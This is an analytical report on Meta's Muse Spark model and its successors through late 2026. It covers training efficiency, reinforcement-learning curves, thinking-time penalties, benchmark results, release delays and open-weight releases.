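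Meta made the same kind of comparison and reported that it could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute", or less than a tenth as much. Microsoft reported a much smaller gain for its own model, a factor of about 1.7 between the second and fifth versions of its design. But Microsoft was comparing versions of a design still in development, while Meta was comparing its recipe with that of a model it had released a year earlier.

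Meta's figure compares recipes, but *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Muse Spark matches Maverick's capabilities with a tenth of the processing. Muse Spark is a much stronger model than Maverick, and Meta may have used more compute to train it. Ten times the efficiency also doesn't make a model ten times better. If α were 0.1, for instance, using the same amount of compute with the better recipe would reduce the avoidable part of the error by only about a fifth.

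The gain could be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, Microsoft warns that improvements in small models often shrink as the models grow, so it tests each change at several sizes. Meta also used a series of models, but it did not say how large they were. Second, Meta counted arithmetic operations rather than time or money. Microsoft tried an alternative design that looked 3% more efficient by that count, but its existing design reached the same quality in 18% less training time.

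Meta also said that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". This comparison presumably excludes the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers do not release.

### What the pass@1 and pass@16 curves show

For reinforcement learning, Meta published curves of pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

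A model's pass@1 and pass@16 scores can be far apart. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each try, and the tries are independent. Its pass@1 is 20%, but the chance that all 16 tries fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so its pass@16 is about 97%. A model that has a 40% chance per try on half the problems and can never solve the other half also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@16 is only about 50%. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, while pass@16 gives some idea of how many problems it can solve at all.

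Both measures rose during Muse Spark's training, and the growth was "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same number of points. Each further point therefore took more steps than the last. Meta concluded that the model was becoming more reliable without its reasoning becoming less diverse.

That was worth checking because *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found a loss of diversity in other models. The reinforcement-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Meta's published curves stop at 16 attempts,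 too few to rule out the same loss in Muse Spark. They also come from the training problems, where improvement is expected.

Meta therefore added a test on held-out problems, which the model had not seen in training. Accuracy rose smoothly on these too, so the model had not just memorised answers. The result would show more if the new problems were very different from the training problems, but Meta did not say how different they were. Khatri and colleagues, for example, held out 1,000 problems at random from the same collection they trained on. Cheng and colleagues tested models on other subjects and found that reinforcement learning in mathematics reliably improved mathematics, but helped some other skills and harmed others.

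Meta also called the gains "predictable". It had some grounds for expecting this, since Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the research at Meta, had worked on exactly that problem the year before. They found that performance in reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the computing power needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted how the next 50,000 would go. They had similar success with Llama 4 Scout. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Scout also learned faster than a smaller 8-billion-parameter model and matched it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

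This curve eventually flattens, while a log-linear one keeps rising. The two findings are compatible, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Muse Spark may have been in that middle stretch, in which case Meta's plot doesn't show where the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of curve and found that the curves' accuracy in predicting later training depended on the training data and the subject.

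### The penalty on thinking time

Longer reasoning often helps, but the model has to write it out, and every token uses computing power and makes the user wait. Meta wants to serve billions of people, so it trained Muse Spark to answer correctly "subject to a penalty on thinking time".

Meta has not published its reward formula. A simple hypothetical one would give 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtract 0.02 for every thousand tokens of reasoning.

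| Solution | Reasoning tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 20,000 | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 |
| Short and correct | 5,000 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Short and wrong | 5,000 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 |

Both correct solutions earn more than the wrong one, but the short one earns most, so training favours solving the problem in fewer words.

During training, Meta saw an abrupt change in how the model solved some tests, including problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At first the model improved by thinking longer. Then it began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further.

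Meta did not explain the turn, but the made-up formula suggests that a gradual improvement in skill could cause a sudden change in reasoning length. Suppose that early in training, long reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and short reasoning 50%. The average reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for long reasoning and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for short, so the model gets more reward for thinking longer. If practice then raises the success rate of short reasoning to 70%, its average reward becomes 0.6, and the model gets more reward for being brief.

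Microsoft did publish its length penalty. It is 0.25 times the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, multiplied by the solution's length as a fraction of the maximum. A half-length solution loses 0.1 points on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 on one it solves 10% of the time. The model can therefore write long solutions to hard problems with little penalty. Microsoft dropped the penalty in the last stage, when it allowed the longest solutions.

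Outside testing suggests that Muse Spark uses tokens efficiently. It used about 59 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' set of ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 used 116 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 158 million, according to *Life After Llama*. Both rivals scored higher, Claude by only a point. The comparison is rough because companies divide text into tokens differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

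### Several agents at once

Meta's other way to get better answers without a long wait is to run several copies of the model as parallel agents. Four agents working at the same time can do four minutes of thinking in about one minute, plus the time needed to combine their results. In Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, the agents propose solutions, refine them and merge them into one answer. Meta reported that this gave better results than a single agent thinking longer, with a comparable delay.

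Pass@16 helps explain the gain but also exaggerates it. If 16 agents each have a 20% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that at least one has the correct answer, but the system still has to select it. Voting may work if three agents agree on the right answer and the other 13 make different mistakes, but if many agents make the same mistake, that answer will win the vote.

Running agents in parallel saves time but not computing power. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the mode needs "substantially more" computing power to answer a question. The benefit can also be uneven. In the same report, the score on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures rose from 87.3% to 93.7%, but the score on a test of practical molecular biology fell from 54.4% to 52.0%. The mode makes most sense for hard problems where a better answer is worth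 the extra computing power.

### What Meta left out

Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, design, training data or the total computing power it used, and it only outlined its methods. The April post gives ratios and the shapes of curves, but almost none of the quantities behind them.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the tenfold gain in efficiency. They would need the small models, or enough detail to train similar ones, and Meta has released neither. They also cannot work out how much compute the reinforcement learning used, because Meta measured it in steps, and a step can be almost any size. One step covered 768 attempts in Khatri and colleagues' standard mathematics runs and 8,192 in Cheng and colleagues'. Since Muse Spark is a closed model, nobody outside Meta can compare it with its base model to see what post-training added.

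Microsoft has disclosed much more without giving its model away. It reported that the model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token, and that it pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens with 8,000 chips of a named type. But it kept the full list of its data sources secret, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders can still test how well Muse Spark answers, how fast it is and how many tokens it uses, which is what matters to most customers. Those tests are little help in predicting whether Meta's next model will improve as predictably as the company expects.

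### How much post-training can add

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably. A good deal of evidence supports the second view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries, the untrained model solved each one at least once. *Select and Improve* (2026), also on mathematics, found that training selected and refined reasoning patterns from pretraining, and observed no new ones.

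But there are exceptions. On the BoxNet puzzle, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both one and 256 attempts, but its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability, so some of the new knowledge presumably came from the teacher. The order of the stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model widened the range of problems it could solve, but reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly made the model more consistent.

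*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile these results by suggesting that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning can make it do so reliably. If it has mastered each step but never combines them, there is no success to reward, and training may achieve nothing. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for learning to begin. If the model can't do the individual steps, it probably needs more pretraining or teaching first.

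Most of this research used models far smaller than those of the leading labs, and many of the training runs were short, so the limits may be looser for a model like Muse Spark. The importance of the base model is better established. Shen, Li and colleagues trained models on chess for *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and found that the quality of pretraining predicted how well the models would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, and the same pattern appeared in a small mathematics model. This supports Meta's decision to rebuild pretraining before anything else. Meta could also have roughly estimated its new model's prospects in January, with much of the post-training still to do, by giving the base model many attempts at hard problems and counting how many it solved at least once.

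## Was the new model as good as Bosworth said?

Bosworth did not name the model he praised, but it was probably an early version of Avocado, the text model that Meta released on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark.

### From the January model to Muse Spark

The press learned of Avocado in December 2025. On 10 December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave Avocado's expected launch as "sometime next spring". Other outlets gave the first quarter of 2026, which Dastin repeated in January. There was already talk of delays inside the company. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* cites a CNBC story in which a Meta spokesperson said training was "going according to plan" and there had been "no meaningful timing changes".

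The best evidence about the model in January is an internal memo by Megan Fu, a product manager at the lab. The Information, a technology news site, described the memo on 4 February, and Wallstreetcn's *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026) dates it to 20 January, the day before Bosworth spoke in Davos. Fu wrote that Avocado had finished pretraining, was the company's most powerful base model to date, and had beaten the best freely downloadable base models in tests. She said that even before post-training, it could compete with leading post-trained models in knowledge, visual perception and handling many languages.

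This closely fits Bosworth's remarks about post-training, and Heath described the employees' model as the first under Wang. The only other text model in the press reports was Watermelon, a planned successor, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. But neither Bosworth nor Heath used the name Avocado, so it is only an inference, though a strong one, that they were referring to it.

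The "tremendous" feedback that Bosworth reported fits less well, since ordinary employees would hardly have said that about a raw base model. Perhaps the feedback came from researchers who know how to test a base model, or the lab may have given Avocado some quick post-training so that staff could try it. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) dates the end of pretraining to late December, which left a few weeks for post-training. The memo counts against this second explanation, unless Fu was describing only the base model.

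The link between Avocado and Muse Spark is much firmer. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), which drew on information from Meta, reports that Avocado was Muse Spark's code name. The efficiency figures also agree. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, the January memo described Avocado as ten times as compute-efficient as Maverick and a hundred times as compute-efficient as Behemoth. In April, Meta made almost the same comparison between Muse Spark and Maverick.

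By March, however, Avocado was the name of several models. TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more* lists the versions that appeared in a menu in the Meta AI interface, including a small one with 9 billion parameters, one called Avocado Mango that could apparently generate images, and one called Avocado Thinking 5.6. If Meta numbers its revisions in the usual way, the model had already been revised many times. Employees in January therefore had, at best, a forerunner of Muse Spark that had received eleven weeks less work.

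### The March delay

On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado's release from mid-March to at least May. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said that the model had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in Meta's own tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Google's year-old Gemini 2.5, but worse than Gemini 3.0 from November. The leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's products, but had not made a decision.

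Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters reported the same day that a person familiar with the matter placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected its release in May or June. This supports the Times report, although both news organisations may have spoken to the same person.

Meta did not dispute the test results in its reply. A spokesperson repeated what Zuckerberg had told investors in January and added that people would see the model "very soon".

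Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argued that if Avocado might be ready in May, Meta had little reason to license a rival's model for the two months in between. He took the talk of licensing as a sign that Avocado "might be a bust" and that Meta might be a year or more from a competitive model. That guess proved wrong within four weeks. TestingCatalog found that the Meta AI interface still seemed to be sending some requests to Gemini, so Meta may have been discussing a larger version of an arrangement it already had.

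PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* contrasts the delay with the January memo, in which Fu had suggested that Avocado could outperform its rivals after post-training. By March it clearly had not. But the memo and the March results are more compatible than they seem. Fu had praised Avocado's knowledge, vision and languages, which a model gets largely from pretraining, while in the March tests it was weak in reasoning, coding and writing, which depend far more on post-training. So the pretraining may well have gone as well as Fu said, with the problems arising in post-training, the stage Bosworth had warned about.

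Meta released the model on 8 April, 27 days after the reports and well before the new date in them. It missed the first-quarter target by eight days but was on time by Bloomberg's date of "next spring" and by the one Heath had reported in January, the first half of the year. Perhaps the last weeks of post-training went better than expected, or the sources had passed on a cautious date. Meta may also have decided to stop waiting for a model that beat every competitor's. On the day of the release, a Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged that the model trailed existing ones in coding.

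### The scores Meta published

Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and anyone with a Facebook or Instagram account could use it for free in the Meta AI app or on its website. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta called the model "small and fast by design" and described it as a test of methods it would later use for larger models.

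The table compares Muse Spark with the best models its rivals had on general release that month. The figures are Meta's, as given in VentureBeat, *Life After Llama* and Meta's announcement, except those credited to Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind *Muse Spark* (2026). Contemplating mode runs several agents at once.

| Test | Mode | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | Single agent | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% |
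| Humanity's Last Exam (Meta) | Single agent | 42.8%, or 50.4% with tools | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Meta) | Contemplating | 58% | — |
| FrontierScience Research | Contemplating | 38% | — |
| HealthBench Hard | Single agent | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 14.8% |
| DeepSearchQA | Single agent | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | Single agent | 77.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 80.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6% |
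| Terminal-Bench Hard (Artificial Analysis) | Single agent | Below all three rivals | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects, and FrontierScience Research contains problems like those in scientific research. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult health questions. In DeepSearchQA, the model has to search the web and compile a complete list of answers. In SWE-Bench Verified, it has to fix bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench, it has to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

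After Llama 4, readers had good reason to ask how Meta had arrived at its numbers. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes some fairly generous choices. On most tests, Meta used the higher of a rival's published score and the score it measured itself. It generally gave every model one attempt per problem, and it averaged the coding score over 15 attempts to reduce the effect of luck. Meta also repaired faulty tests in five of the 500 SWE-Bench problems, which can't have changed the score by more than a percentage point.

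The lead on DeepSearchQA means little, because it is only 1.1 points and Meta chose the search engine and ran the rival models in its own test system. Meta warned that other companies' models might do better with tools designed for them.

Muse Spark led in health on HealthBench Hard. More than 1,000 physicians had helped Meta select training data on the subject, which seems to have improved the score. But scores on that test vary so widely between otherwise similar models that they probably depend a good deal on whether a developer trained for this kind of answer. On another medical test, which includes X-rays and other clinical images, Muse Spark scored 78.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.3.

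The two Contemplating scores need the most care. Meta presented this mode as a competitor to Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro, which also spend far more computing power on each question, so comparing the 58% score with the ordinary versions of Gemini and GPT would be unfair. On FrontierScience Research, Meta averaged eight of its own model's answers to each question but collected only one from Deep Think, which makes Deep Think's score less reliable. Contemplating mode was also not generally available on release day, so Meta was again advertising scores that most users could not reproduce, though this time it said plainly that the mode would arrive gradually.

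### What outside testers found

Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access, and the firm's results mostly agreed with Meta's. On MMMU-Pro, a test of problems with pictures and diagrams, Meta reported 80.4% and Artificial Analysis measured 80.5%, the second-best result it had seen. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis's figure was about three points lower than Meta's. Neither difference resembles the gap between the two versions of Maverick.

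Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. It came fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with 57 each and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53. Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13. (Maverick's score of 49 in 2025 came from an older set of seven tests and can't be compared with these.) Some of the improvement reflects the move to a reasoning model, but the firm still concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in one release.

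That was too generous about practical work. The firm's GDPval-AA test rates models by comparing their work on tasks from real jobs. Muse Spark's rating was 1427, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4, 1648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1320 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer GPT-5.4's work to Muse Spark's about four times in five, and Muse Spark's to Gemini's about two times in three. On a combined index of coding tests, Muse Spark scored 47, ten points below GPT-5.4. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 42.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored about 76.

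Other testers also ranked the model near the top but not first. Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026) put it third on the firm's own index, with 65.66%. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* reports its score on an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The score was close to Claude 4.6's, in a week when the highest score rose to 158. The article gives the wrong release date for Muse Spark, so its other details may also be unreliable.

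The most surprising result came from LMArena, the site where Meta had embarrassed itself a year earlier. In its Code Arena, people ask models to build working websites and apps, then rank the results. LMArena's *Muse Spark debuts at #7 in the Code Arena* announced that the model had made Meta the third-best lab there and ranked above both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coding index measures something different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict it. People looking at a finished website notice its design and whether the buttons work, and a model with good vision may do well at that. Fixing a fault deep inside a large program is a different kind of problem. Given what happened with Maverick, a popular vote is also the weakest evidence Meta could offer of its recovery.

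### What early users found

In *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, Willison (2026) asked the model on its release day to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle, his usual test for a new model. The fast Instant mode drew a mangled bicycle and a poor pelican. The slower Thinking mode got the shape of the bicycle right and gave the bird a helmet, which Willison called "not a bad job at all".

Willison was more impressed by the tools around the model. When he asked, the chatbot described 16 of them in detail, including web search, a search through Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts, and a place to run programs. Another tool finds and counts objects in pictures, and he used it to label the parts of a raccoon's hat and to count the pelicans in a photograph. But he held back his verdict until developers could connect their own software to the model, because "the real test" was what they could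 build with it. In April only a few selected partners could connect their software.

Williams, writing twelve days after the release, described the first reviews as mostly positive, or at least not relentlessly negative like those of Llama 4. However, he suspected that the benchmark scores overstated how useful the model was. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were better at the part of post-training that gives a model judgement and resourcefulness, and that Meta's habit of managing by numbers might help it catch up but not lead. The model's weak GDPval-AA rating is consistent with his suspicion. Wang also admitted that there were "certainly rough edges we will polish over time".

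### "Very good" compared with what?

Bosworth was right if the new model is compared with Meta's earlier ones. The January memo, the anonymous sources in March and the independent tests in April all put it ahead of Llama 4, and the April tests put it far ahead. Even people disappointed in Avocado did not say it was worse than its predecessor.

Avocado was probably not very good yet compared with the models that rivals were offering in January. Gemini 3.0 had been out for two months when Bosworth spoke. Avocado was still behind it in March, after Meta had had seven more weeks to improve its model, so the version that employees tried in January was almost certainly behind too, at least in reasoning, coding and writing. It may have matched the leading models in the areas that Fu named, but only Meta's own staff had tested that.

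The finished model caught up with some of January's competition. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark above GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already released when Bosworth spoke, according to a second article from Tech Jack Solutions. By the time Muse Spark was finished, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.4 and Google to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against those models, Muse Spark was good with images and health questions, average in general reasoning, and behind in coding and long tasks. Anthropic had also just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model available to only a handful of companies, so the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 made Meta's position look slightly better than it was.

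Bosworth's praise is easiest to defend as a judgement of an unfinished model. The base model deserved it because it could compete with finished models in several areas, and he told reporters that work remained. But "very good" was too generous for a product Meta could have offered customers that month. Investors, who had gone a year without a new Meta model, seemed satisfied with the result in April. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day it was released, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

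### Closed first, partly open later

In January, people at Meta were still discussing whether and how to release the new model's weights. Bloomberg had reported in December that Avocado might be a closed model, so that Meta could control it and sell access. That would be a sharp change for a company whose Llama models had been downloaded 1.2 billion times by early 2026, according to VentureBeat.

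Two days before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would eventually offer versions of the new models under an open-source licence, but wanted to keep some parts to itself and check that the open versions did not create new safety risks. Muse Spark was released as a closed model. Kahn pointed out that it was even harder to access than the paid models of Meta's rivals, since most outside developers could not connect to it at all. Wang wrote that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions", and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported.

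Developers had some reason to doubt this. When VentureBeat asked whether Meta had stopped developing Llama, a spokesperson said only that the current Llama models would remain available.

Meta began to keep the promise four months later. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and said it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, a newer and more powerful version of the April model. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed strong open models to compete with those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

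Meta had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but took a little over nine weeks. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Customers had been able to use the same version through Meta's paid service since early August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) finally disclosed the open model's size. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time, roughly twice Maverick's total and two and a half times the number Maverick uses at once. Meta did not say whether the April version was the same size. The company also gave the open version extra safety training, because it cannot monitor or update copies that other people run.

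Anyone can download the weights, but memory requirements and the licence limit their use. Meta advertises that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in two bytes, as developers commonly do, would take about 1,630 gigabytes, so the version for the Macs must use a more compact format. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some commercial users need other terms.

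Meta claimed only to have the best American open-weight model. On 21 November, Muse Spark Open ranked 37th in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026). It was 1.4 points ahead of Inkling 2 Mini, a brand-new open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, but behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Both are Chinese competitors of the kind Zuckerberg had said America needed to challenge.

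Meta has kept its strongest work closed. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, shortly before Muse Spark Open, and Wang gave security and performance as reasons for not releasing its weights. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that powerful AI should not belong to a few companies. It is much closer to the plan Axios described in April, under which Meta would share some versions and hold back what it considered too valuable or too risky.

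## Did Meta catch up with the leading labs later in 2026?

Meta nearly caught up in the autumn, then fell back. In October its best model was two points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, and Meta's models dropped well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The table lists the closed text models Meta released after April, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The company has revised the index repeatedly, so a score means little unless it is compared with the highest score on the same version.

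| Model | Released | Purpose | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Index score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Low-cost agents and coding | $1.25 / $4.25 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Better office work | $1.25 / $4.25 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Better office work and science | $1.25 / $4.25 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |
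| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Long personal and professional tasks | Subscribers only | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Long personal and professional tasks | $4 / $20 | 44 (November) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 (late October) |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Small tasks that agents repeat | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 (late October) |

### Three updates to Muse Spark

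Muse Spark 1.1 came out two days after Meta's image and video generators. Zuckerberg said Meta was aiming for "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", as quoted in Weiss's (2026) *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. For the first time, developers could pay to connect their own software to a Meta model. The service began as a US-only preview with a waiting list, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

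Meta compared the update with older OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Weiss noted that it left out their newest ones. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) made that comparison. The update scored 51 on its index, eight points more than the April version but nine fewer than Claude Fable 5. It cost about $0.26 per task, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4, which had the same score. It came third of all models on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but like the April model it was weak at tasks from real jobs. In mid-July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 69 on an index of coding agents, where the best combination of model and software scored 80.

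*Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that the model took first place on two other leaderboards, MCP Atlas and JobBench. But Meta owns part of Scale AI, which runs MCP Atlas, so that result is less independent than it looks.

The August update focused on office work, where the model had been weak. Its rating on realistic job tasks rose from 1371 to 1631, the fifth-highest of any model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The model used more tokens to reach that score, which raised the cost to $0.40 per task.

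When Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark 1.3 in September, the headline was "Meta reaches the frontier." That was a fair description on its index, where the version on general release scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. Only Anthropic's models scored higher. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, against $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A version that Meta offered only to selected partners scored 62.

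These results are weak evidence about the January model. If Meta kept the same base model from January to September, later training produced all the gains, and Fu's praise of that base model in the January memo looks better founded than it did in April. The unchanged price from July to September is consistent with this. But a company can replace a base model without changing the price, and the context window had grown from 262,000 tokens to a million by July, so Meta had made more than minor changes. A score from September is also no evidence that the version employees tried in January was already "very good".

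### Muse Wonder, formerly Watermelon

The successor code-named Watermelon arrived on 12 October in two versions, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" in an interview with Fried (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Meta trained them at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre, and used larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3 had, so they are even weaker evidence about the January model. But they do support Zuckerberg's more modest claim in January that the first models would show a "rapid trajectory".

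Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) emphasises two abilities, one of which is "Active Memory". This means remembering important facts about a user between conversations and retrieving those that matter to the task at hand. Retrieval is probably harder. If someone mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a dinner menu in June, the model has to recognise that the allergy is relevant without being reminded of it.

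"Active Focus" means persisting with a difficult goal. The model should try another approach when one fails, work around obstacles and adapt to new information. It should also ask for clarification when needed and check with the user before taking important actions. Both terms describe behaviour rather than a particular technique. Meta says it trained the models on many kinds of long tasks.

The evidence on memory comes from Meta's own test, MemoryBench, on which Muse Wonder scored 85.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from an automated news site, points out that Meta's description of the test does not give the number of questions. A four-point gap could easily be luck on 200 questions, but almost certainly not on 5,000.

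The evidence on focus is better. In Meta's results, Wonder Full scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, which tests work on long software projects. Its score on the benchmark's official leaderboard is 53.1%, according to PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. That is still first place, but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

According to the forum post, one of the Wonder models came first in seven of the 14 rows in Meta's full table, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six. Wonder Full took most of Meta's first places, but it is available only with a subscription to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, at $50 a month or more. Companies that build products on Meta's paid service get the ordinary Muse Wonder, which beat all three rival models in only four rows.

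Meta also tried to address the suspicion that it trains models to do well on popular tests. It compared scores on the kinds of tasks it had trained for with scores on other kinds. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than would be expected from Muse Spark 1.3's results, and Meta attributed this to the larger base model. The result is encouraging, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

### A harder index

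On 27 October, the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded more than half of the tests in its index. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for companies to prepare for, now make up 60% of the score. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

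If the ranking included Wonder Full, that model scored at most 50. Two weeks earlier, it had scored 56 on the old index, three points more than GPT-6 Astra (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). After the revision, Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Astra gained four points, so the new tests seem to have suited Meta's models less well than their closest rivals.

The older Muse Spark 1.3 fell further. The version for partners had scored 62 in September. It scored 48 on an intermediate version of the index, shown in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and 37 on the new one. Artificial Analysis puts the median for similarly priced models on the new index at 44.

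One explanation is that Meta had prepared its models too closely for well-known public tests. Another is that the index now gives less weight to what Meta is good at. Knowledge work counts for a quarter of the new score, and the firm dropped the test of real job tasks on which Muse Spark had improved so much. The overall scores can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

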